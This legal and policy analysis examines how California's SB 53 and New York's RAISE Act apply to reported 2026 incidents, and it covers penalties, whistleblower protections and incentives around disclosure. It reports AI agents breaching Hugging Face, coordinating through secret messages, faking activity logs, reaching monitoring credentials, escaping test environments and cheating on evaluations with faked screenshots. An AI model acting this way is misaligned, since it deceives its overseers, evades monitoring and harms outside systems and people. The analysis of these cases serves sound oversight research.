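Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarizes a technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. Inside OpenAI's network, they could read 956 stored secrets, including a security monitoring tool's credentials.

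Around the end of May, one OpenAI team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to agents using the message board, but they decided the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The breach killed or injured no one, and the known financial harm was far below $1 billion. It therefore falls outside the first three categories, even though "loss of control" describes it fairly well. OpenAI had to report it only if it met the fourth.

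#### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but uncertain. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. But they might simply have used every available means to finish the task, and no public evidence at the time showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing.

Later evidence changed this considerably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated together and published their findings in late August. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

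Secret messages alone might just be a way to coordinate, but faked logs are much harder to explain innocently. Developers use activity logs to see what their models have done, so falsifying them looks like a deceptive technique against the developer that subverts its monitoring. The statute requires deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, so OpenAI could still argue that the agents faked the entries to satisfy some step in the test rather than to avoid being caught. Courts have no settled way to decide a model's purpose, but a sensible court would probably look at what the false entries concealed.

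#### Was it an evaluation designed to elicit this?

The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion, since nothing suggests that OpenAI planned for an attack on a real company. Some news reports treated OpenAI's evaluation as excluded. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was conducting.

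An earlier case shows where the exclusion might apply. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed system and send a message. The model succeeded, then gained access to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. If it had deceived Anthropic to get out, the exclusion would probably cover the escape the researcher had asked for, but it is much less clear whether it would cover the internet access.

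#### Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?

This is the hardest element. Arnold and Llerena found the breach "quite attenuated" from an event that might kill dozens of people or destroy $1 billion in property. They also noted that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase risk somewhat, so a capable attack does not by itself show a *material* increase. The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase. A court might compare the model's risk with that of earlier models, or with what the developer believed the risk to be the day before.

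The state can reasonably reply that the fourth category requires increased risk rather than damage, so the small loss at Hugging Face doesn't settle the question. The breach involved an unsupervised cyberattack and a model that evaded its developer's control, both of which the statute lists as ways a catastrophe could happen. The state can also point to the August findings that hundreds of agents cooperated over a channel that staff had seen and left open, and that they reached credentials for a tool meant to detect intruders. If the same agents had pursued something more harmful than test answers, OpenAI might not have stopped them in time.

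#### What Cal OES decided

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later explained to Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but it does not show which element of the fourth category the breach lacked.

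Snow's conclusion was defensible given what the public knew in July. He spoke before OpenAI's technical report and METR's findings came out, and those findings make the case for requiring a report stronger than the case against it, though the element of increased risk is still open to dispute. If OpenAI did have to report, the deadline depends on what counts as discovery. If the alarm on 27 June counts, the report was due by 12 July, before Hugging Face had announced anything; if discovery came only when OpenAI learned of the faked logs, it was due some weeks later. If the Attorney General sued over a missing report, a court, not Cal OES, would decide what the statute means. California has sued over the breach, but under other laws.

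METR's findings also have limits. OpenAI confined the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed odd activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. Their report therefore gives much more evidence about the models' behavior than about when OpenAI should have realized what was happening, on which SB 53's reporting deadline depends.

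Even a timely report might have given the state less information than OpenAI later volunteered, because the form requires so little. But it could have alerted Cal OES to a problem in early July, while the test was still running.

### Anthropic's incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

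No deaths or injuries came to light, so these incidents also depend on the fourth category. They do not meet its first element, which requires deception "against the frontier developer". The models' recklessness was not deception, and the malicious package may have been deceptive toward anyone who downloaded it, but not toward Anthropic. The models also had little need to subvert Anthropic's controls, because Anthropic had accidentally left the connection open. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents, which is correct if Anthropic's account of the facts is accurate.

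That account comes from Anthropic, the company whose duty is in question, though it had little obvious reason to publish a damaging assessment and then slant this one point. Neither act requires developers to look for deception, so a developer that wants to avoid reporting can look less hard for it.

A developer has nothing to report if its model breaks into a hospital's records without faking anything and no one gets hurt, but it may have to report a much smaller intrusion in which the model fakes a log. Deception is a poor test for which break-ins developers should have to report to the state, though it is a good reason to worry about a model, since a developer can't correct behavior it doesn't see.

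### Attempts to widen the duty

As of early December 2026, neither California nor New York had changed its definition. California enacted two related laws in September, SB 813 and AB 1405. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognized system for auditing AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for risk, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Newsom asked for a fix to the reporting gap after signing both laws, so neither appears to have closed it.

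That request is in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September. Newsom asked for recommendations on updating the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order suggests that his administration also thought the existing definition missed them. The recommendations, released on 18 November, call for expanded incident reporting and verified plans for containing and shutting down models, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They have no legal force unless the Legislature acts on them.

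Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They consider how to triage that information one of the choices that will shape the law for years.

In August, OpenAI asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company wanted monitoring during training and testing for signs of serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. This would address the weakness in both reporting deadlines, which start only when a developer notices an incident. But monitoring helps the state only if the developer has to report what it sees. If California adopted the monitoring duty without changing the definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI would have to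 detect another breach like the one at Hugging Face sooner, but could still argue that it need not report it.

Arnold and Llerena make the most detailed proposal. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they would base the duty on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about risk, for example because it was unexpected or revealed a security failure. They also want more visibility into unreleased models that developers use internally, since those are often the most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. An agency with limited power to write rules could adjust the list of reportable incidents as some kinds became familiar.

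### The case against reporting too much

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation because it builds "rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". This is a fair argument against making developers report hypothetical harms, but now a weak one against making them report break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which have happened repeatedly.

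The practical objections are stronger. An office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. Before the breach, METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every deception were reportable, developers would have to file a report whenever a model did this, and Cal OES would need far more staff to read them.

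Reporting can also penalize developers who test thoroughly. A company that runs many difficult tests will find more bad behavior than one that runs a few easy ones, and its longer record of incidents may make it look worse. To address this, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine and anonymize some reports, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments so that a company can't avoid reporting by not testing. Such minimum requirements would move SB 53 some way toward a safety showing.

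A short deadline can also interfere with the response to an incident, because the people who understand an attack best are the ones trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena would let developers send a brief notice first and a full account later, and would allow periodic reports for less urgent events. This seems right, and it also weakens the objection about the burden of reporting. The present form takes perhaps an hour to complete, so legislators could require it for many more events and keep the narrow definition for any longer report they decide to add.

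A better trigger might be unauthorized access. A developer would send a short notice whenever one of its models entered an outside system without permission. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, all four of Anthropic's incidents, and an attack on a German website in May, which, according to Mission Local, OpenAI had not disclosed before Reuters reported it. It would not cover the fake screenshot. Nobody would have to decide what the model intended or estimate the chance of a catastrophe before filing. Stolen weights and models that escaped without breaking into anything would need separate rules.

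California's Legislature ended its session on 31 August, so a change to SB 53 is unlikely before 2027. New York may be able to add reporting requirements sooner, because the RAISE Act lets the DFS office consider adding them by rule.

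## Penalties, enforcement and how a false statement comes to light

A large frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk in California faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, misses an incident report or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on the "severity of the violation", which the Legislature did not define. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York also fines large developers for each day they fail to file their disclosure statement, but the fine is minor for companies of this size.

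Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the million-dollar penalties. A customer who relied on a false statement can't, and neither can a rival that told the truth and lost business.

Earlier versions of these laws, and the vetoed SB 1047, had higher maximums.

| Law | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
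| SB 53, before its last amendments | $10 million, for the worst repeat violations |
| SB 53, as enacted | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | $10 million, and $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, and $3 million for later violations |

The lower figures are defensible because many violations will be late filings or disputes over an unclear sentence, and a large fine for breaking a precise promise would give companies even more reason to make vague ones. But the same cap applies to a company that deliberately reports a failed weapons test as a success.

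Neither act fines developers below the revenue threshold, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to them. An independent start-up with $400 million in revenue could knowingly make a false claim that its model is harmless and owe no fine under SB 53. Older laws partly close this gap. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General and some local prosecutors sue for up to $2,500 per violation over any "unlawful" business practice, which generally includes breaking another statute. New York's Attorney General can similarly sue a business for repeated or persistent illegal acts.

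### When a false statement would pay

For a company that only just counts as large, with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of sales. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is about ten minutes of sales.

Suppose a test suggests that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If the company reports this honestly, it will have to delay the release for *n* days while it builds better safeguards, and each day will cost it *D* dollars. It could instead report a clean result and release the model now. If *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance that the company has to pay it, the expected cost of lying is *pF*. Considering only the fine, the lie pays when

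*nD* > *pF*, or equivalently *D* > *pF*/*n*.

The table gives the break-even value of *D* for a single $1 million fine. If a day's delay costs more than the amount shown, lying is profitable.

| Chance of paying the fine | 1-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $33,333 | $11,111 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $16,667 | $5,556 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $3,333 | $1,111 |

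The company with $500 million in revenue takes in about $1.37 million a day. If the delay costs it 1 percent of that, *D* is $13,700 and a 30-day delay costs $411,000. A $1 million fine would then deter the lie only if the chance of paying it were above 41 percent. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the same delay costs $41 million, so the fine would not deter the lie even if the company were sure to be fined.

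Revenue overstates the loss because a delay only postpones some sales. But even if the real cost to the bigger company were a tenth as much, about $4 million, it would still be four times the maximum fine.

A developer pays only if the state discovers the lie, decides to sue and wins. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of paying, *p*, is only 12.5 percent, and even New York's original $10 million penalty has an expected cost of $1.25 million. Restoring the old maximums would therefore do little, by itself, to deter the richest developers.

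### Other costs of lying

The calculation assumes a single violation, but neither act sets a rule for counting violations. If a company made the same false claim in a transparency report, two blog posts and a podcast, a court could treat this as one violation or four.

Under older laws, courts have counted very large numbers of violations in a single case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so a court that counted the same way could impose a very large fine. The court would still have to match the amount to the severity of the conduct, and the US Constitution forbids excessive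 fines.

SB 53 provides for fines but not injunctions. Under the Unfair Competition Law, however, a court can order a company to stop an unlawful practice. An order halting sales of a model could cost the company more than the delay it lied to avoid.

Courts can sometimes make a company give up what it gained, but the deterrent is limited because a company that isn't caught keeps everything. If the company with $50 billion in revenue had to surrender the $41 million and pay the fine, lying would still be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above about 98 percent. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the chance of discovery, whatever the penalty.

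Investors can sue too, if the developer or its parent company has sold them shares. The shareholders who accused Massey Energy of misrepresenting its safety record settled for $265 million. An AI developer's safety assurances might affect its share price less than a mining company's do, but the Massey settlement was 265 times as large as a $1 million fine.

Reputational damage is harder to estimate. OpenAI's training delay in August 2026 probably cost far more than any fine available under SB 53. But the delay followed a public breach, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a bad test result that nobody outside had seen.

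### Employees who report a false statement

The people most likely to know that a safety claim is false work for the company that made it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them, or use a contract or policy to silence them, for making certain disclosures to:

- the Attorney General;
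- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over them at the company;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground applies even if the developer describes a dangerous model truthfully and breaks no rule. The employee can then safely tell the Attorney General about the danger, although the Attorney General may have no SB 53 violation to sue over.

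Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Someone who uses it should get monthly updates. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

SB 53 does shift a burden of proof to the developer in retaliation lawsuits. Suppose an evaluator tells the Attorney General that a transparency report misstates a test result, and the company fires her two months later. Once she shows that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

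California's general whistleblower law already had the same two steps, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that courts must follow them. In that case, a paint salesman said he was fired after refusing to help spoil slow-selling paint. Legislatures shift the burden of proof to the employer because it knows why it fired someone and holds the records. SB 53 makes a developer prove only why it punished an employee, not why it thought a model was safe, even though the developer usually knows more about its models than the state does.

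Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover may also learn of a false statement, such as a marketing manager who finds out that the company's slides contain invented test results. General California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law gives employees some protection because it covers violations and substantial, specific dangers to public health or safety.

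#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

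The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to the way communication with METR, the outside evaluator that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, was handled. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

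SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is right. METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not one of the four recipients the statute lists. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also reported a danger or violation to someone with authority over them and that report had contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway, and a serious breach of its information policies might be enough.

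SB 53 leaves developers free to restrict what their employees tell outside evaluators, who can often recognize a misleading description of a test more easily than a government lawyer can. This is an important gap for laws that depend on truthful statements. Developers do have secrets to protect, including stolen passwords and unpatched security flaws, which an evaluator could leak. A legislature could protect employees only when they disclose information to an approved evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

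### Documents and subpoenas

The state can also look for discrepancies in a developer's documents. A developer that redacts its framework or transparency report must keep the full text for five years, so investigators can compare it with the public version. But SB 53 does not require the developer to keep the test results, chat logs or drafts behind those documents. A company that routinely deletes evaluation records after a month violates SB 53 only if it promised in its framework to keep them, though other law forbids destroying evidence once a lawsuit is likely.

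California's Attorney General can issue an investigative subpoena for a company's internal records before filing any lawsuit. If the company does not comply, the state can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. But the Attorney General needs some reason to start looking. That may come from an employee's complaint, an outside victim, or a watchdog that compares two published documents, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

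Investigators also need enough technical knowledge to ask for the right records. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has been expanding his office's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. New York's Attorney General has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

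In New York, staff at the DFS office could compare a company's confidential filings with its public claims and pass any conflicting material to the Attorney General. For example, an internal-use summary might describe a model escaping its test environment while the company claims on its website that no model ever has. Large developers pay the office's costs, so it has a source of money for technical staff.

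As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have issued any rule requiring developers to submit the evidence behind their safety claims. Such a rule would make false statements much easier to find. It is uncertain whether the office could adopt one under its power to consider further reporting requirements, and a developer might challenge it in court as an attempt to restore duties that the Legislature removed.

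### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's investigation of OpenAI shows how much a subpoena can uncover and a company can withhold. Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It served the subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

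OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

The difference does not by itself prove that OpenAI lied. The list might have been accurate if OpenAI described the 27 incidents as examples. It would have been misleading if OpenAI implied that they were all the incidents it knew of. The two numbers may also depend on different definitions of losing control. The public learned the larger number only because the state had asked.

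In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knows about. It describes OpenAI's response as "a smattering of publicly available information", the company's own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state calls this stonewalling, as *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports. A company may object to a subpoena that is too broad or asks for privileged material, so a court would need to see the requests and objections before deciding whether OpenAI behaved improperly.

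#### Claims under older law

The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and cites two older bodies of California law on its first page.

| Claim | What the law covers | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | An order to stop the practices, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution and surrender of profits |
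| Public nuisance | Interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people | An order to end the nuisance |

SB 53 is not cited there, and neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), mentions a claim under it. The case relies on the older laws. SB 53 could still become part of the case if the state argues that OpenAI committed an "unlawful" practice by violating it.

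The state's claim that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" would fit that argument well. If one of those policies was the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had named in May as its framework under SB 53, breaking it would violate the duty to comply. If the policy was the voluntary Preparedness Framework, the state would have to rely on what OpenAI told the public about following it.

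The maximum penalty per violation is $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law and $1 million under SB 53, so the state would need 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum SB 53 fine. That may not be difficult if a court counts each misleading communication to each customer as a separate violation.

The nuisance claim is less about truthfulness than about danger. California argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. The companies later settled for $305 million. The lead paint was still on the walls of those homes, but the attack on Hugging Face ended after about two and a half days, so California will probably have to show that OpenAI's testing remains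 dangerous. It points to later incidents involving foreign government health databases and OpenAI's own systems.

If California wins on this claim, a court could order safer testing, which SB 53 does not require. But the burden would be on the state to prove the danger, not on OpenAI to prove that its testing is safe, and the judgment would come long after the tests it concerns.

#### OpenAI's reply

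OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would keep doing so.

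Pusateri has a point about the industry, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. That might persuade a judge that escapes are hard to prevent. But it is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people about how well it controlled its tests, because a company that finds its models hard to contain can disclose that.

Boone's point about transparency is stronger. He says the state cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings helps prosecutors. Courts could reduce that fear by giving companies credit for prompt disclosure and reserving the heaviest penalties for concealment. SB 53 allows this because its fines depend on the severity of the violation.

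#### Other suits under older law

Other plaintiffs are using general laws against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. By naming Altman, it has also put a person's own money at risk, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed on 14 October. These cases mostly concern ordinary users and include claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. SB 53's truthfulness duties do not cover such claims.

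Private groups have also used the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties, and they must show that they themselves lost money or property because of the challenged practice. That may be hard for an advocacy group whose main complaint is a risk to everyone.

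California does not have that problem, and its lawsuit gives it stronger ways to get information than it had during the investigation. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the state can demand internal records, question OpenAI's employees under oath, and ask the judge to punish the company if it withholds evidence. The state could then compare what OpenAI's staff knew about each escape with what the company told the public that week.

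## What the laws can and cannot make developers find out

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act orders a developer to study its models, but the ban on false statements might force developers to do so anyway. The argument goes like this:

1. A large frontier developer can't avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because it must publish a framework and summaries of its assessments.
2. If it makes a materially false or misleading statement, the good-faith exception protects it only if the statement was reasonable.
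3. A statement about risk is reasonable only if the developer has a basis for it.
4. A developer gets a basis by investigating.

So a large developer must investigate. If this is right, the two states get much of what a safety showing would give them without writing a testing standard.

The argument works well against a developer that wants to reassure people. A developer that announces that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon needs competent tests to support that claim. Even a correct guess could be misleading under *Omnicare* if the developer had no grounds for it. The argument is much weaker against a developer that would rather not know, because such a developer can say little, admit ignorance or promise few tests.

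### Saying little

A large developer must publish the results of its assessments, but it doesn't have to draw a conclusion from them. It could write, "We ran the two biology tests named in our framework. The model scored 61 percent on one and 48 percent on the other. No outside evaluator took part." The company could defend this statement with accurate records of its tests, without knowing whether a model that scores 61 percent is dangerous.

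The argument from reasonableness is therefore weaker than it seems. A developer must know what it did, which is easier than knowing what its model can do. Describing its framework accurately is also easier, because the framework mostly covers the company's own procedures.

A score reported without context can still mislead. If the company knows that trained virologists average 40 percent on the same test and calls its model's 61 percent "moderate", it has arguably told a half-truth. But neither law requires the company to find out how virologists score.

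### Admitting ignorance

A company that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can truthfully say so, but it has to choose its words carefully. It can say "We have not tested for this" without investigating anything. To say "We tested for this and could not reach a conclusion", it needs a test good enough that an inconclusive result is informative. "Nobody can yet tell whether models like this are dangerous" is a claim about the whole field, and would be misleading if a competitor had already published a workable test. "We are not aware of any evidence of danger" could also mislead, because most readers will assume that the company looked for evidence.

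The developer's ignorance must also be genuine. If an engineer has watched the model design a working toxin, the company can't safely say it doesn't know whether the model can, even if nobody told the executive who signed the statement. A court might attribute the engineer's knowledge to the company, or find that the executive should have asked.

A company that admits ignorance may lose customers, and the admission could hurt it in a negligence suit if the model later harms someone. These pressures may lead a company to investigate, but they come from customers and older law.

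A developer can be honest and still not know what its models have done, as Anthropic's search for escaped models shows. The company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins, which it disclosed on 30 July 2026. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity.

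If Anthropic had announced in July that it knew of only three incidents, the statement would have been honest and probably reasonable, so the good-faith exception would have covered it. SB 53 required neither the first search nor the much larger second one. The company started looking after OpenAI's breach became public, and it found the fourth incident because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

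### Promising few tests

A transparency report covers only assessments under the framework, so a developer that promises fewer tests has fewer results to publish. It can run other tests, treat them as research outside the framework, and keep the results private as long as nothing in the report suggests that the published list is complete.

Nathan Calvin of Encode has accused Anthropic of being the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own safety policy, and says the weaker document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the separate framework was necessary for flexibility. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

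Both men may be right. A company can sincerely want a stricter law for everyone while promising as little as possible under the existing law, since a strict promise exposes only the company that makes it. OpenAI made a similar choice in May when it named its looser document the binding one. If two of the developers most willing to discuss catastrophic risk have separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones, developers less willing to discuss it will probably promise even less.

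### When silence counts as bad news

Two economics papers from 1981 might still support the case for truthfulness duties. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both show that buyers can learn the truth from sellers who are free to stay silent but cannot lie.

Suppose every developer knows its model's safety score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay more for a safer model. If a developer publishes nothing, customers assume its score is the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. The silent developers now average 25, so those above 25 gain by publishing too. This continues until every developer has a reason to publish except one with the lowest possible score.

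Punishing lies is enough to make developers test for a risk only under several conditions, and few of them hold for catastrophic risk. Where they do hold, competition pushes developers to test, because one that writes "we have not tested for this" loses customers until it does.

Low-scoring developers will publish only if publishing does them little harm. A developer that publishes may reveal trade secrets or make statements that a future plaintiff can quote. If that harm is equivalent to losing 10 points of its score, every developer below 20 stays silent. A developer at 15, for example, would gain only 5 points over the silent average of 10, which is less than the 10 points it would lose.

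Customers also have to know that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that bad news can hide among honest ignorance. Suppose three-quarters of developers have run a test, and outsiders can't tell which ones. A developer with a score below 33 will then keep quiet, because customers give a silent developer the benefit of the doubt. The arithmetic works out as follows:

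| Silent developers | Share of all developers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran the test | 1/4 | 50 |
| Ran it and scored below 33⅓ | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 | 16⅔ |
| Both groups together | 1/2 | 33⅓ |

A developer that scored 20 on the test does better by staying silent, because customers treat a silent developer as if it had scored 33. A law could prevent this by requiring every developer to run the test, since no developer could then plausibly claim not to know its score.

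Readers also have to notice what is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a laboratory test of this. Participants were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld from them, and on average they guessed that it was better than it was. Some readers of a system card are experts who know what to look for, but a missing test is easy to overlook in a 200-page document.

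Finally, readers have to care enough about safety to pay less for a model that may be less safe. Most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers, so a customer may prefer a cheaper or more capable model whatever its safety score. Developers scored poorly on risk in the 2024 transparency index, before SB 53, which suggests that silence did not hurt them much.

### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

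A duty to publish test results can make a developer less willing to test. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell modeled this problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of the information firms already have. But firms learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad results private.

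Arnold and Llerena apply the same logic to AI laws. If a developer must report only when it does a risk assessment, and no law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the developer is "incentivized to skip risk assessments or to conduct them less rigorously". SB 53's internal-use summary requirement works this way, so a developer that does no assessment has nothing to summarize.

Suppose a company is considering a test of whether its new model would sabotage safety research. If the test goes well, the company can include a reassuring paragraph in its next summary. If it goes badly, the company has a document that the Attorney General can subpoena, can no longer honestly say that it doesn't know, and must report the result if the test counts as an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company concerned only with its legal position would skip the test.

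Companies weigh more than legal risk when deciding whether to test. A developer that uses a model to write its own code will want to know whether the model sabotages the work, and its safety researchers will want to run the test even if the lawyers advise against it. The legal incentive to avoid testing matters most for expensive tests of remote dangers, whose results have little practical use to the company.

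Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements that would weaken this incentive. They also cite METR's argument that periodic reports would reduce the pressure on a company to rush an assessment just before a release.

### Europe and Illinois

The California and New York laws lack four requirements that would bring them closer to a safety showing: a minimum set of tests, an acceptable level of risk, an outside audit, and a rule against releasing a model that fails. The European Union has adopted a version of most of these in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models.

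| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whatever the developer promises in its framework | State-of-the-art evaluations, with four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Acceptable risk | No required level | No common level, but each signatory must set criteria and justify them |
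| Outside scrutiny | The developer describes its approach to using third parties | Independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified |
| Release | The developer decides | The signatory may proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable |

The code requires signatories to make most of a safety showing. A signatory must investigate a risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and explain that conclusion in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, so writing "we have not tested for this" isn't enough. If it concludes that the risk is too high, it must reduce the risk before going further with development or release.

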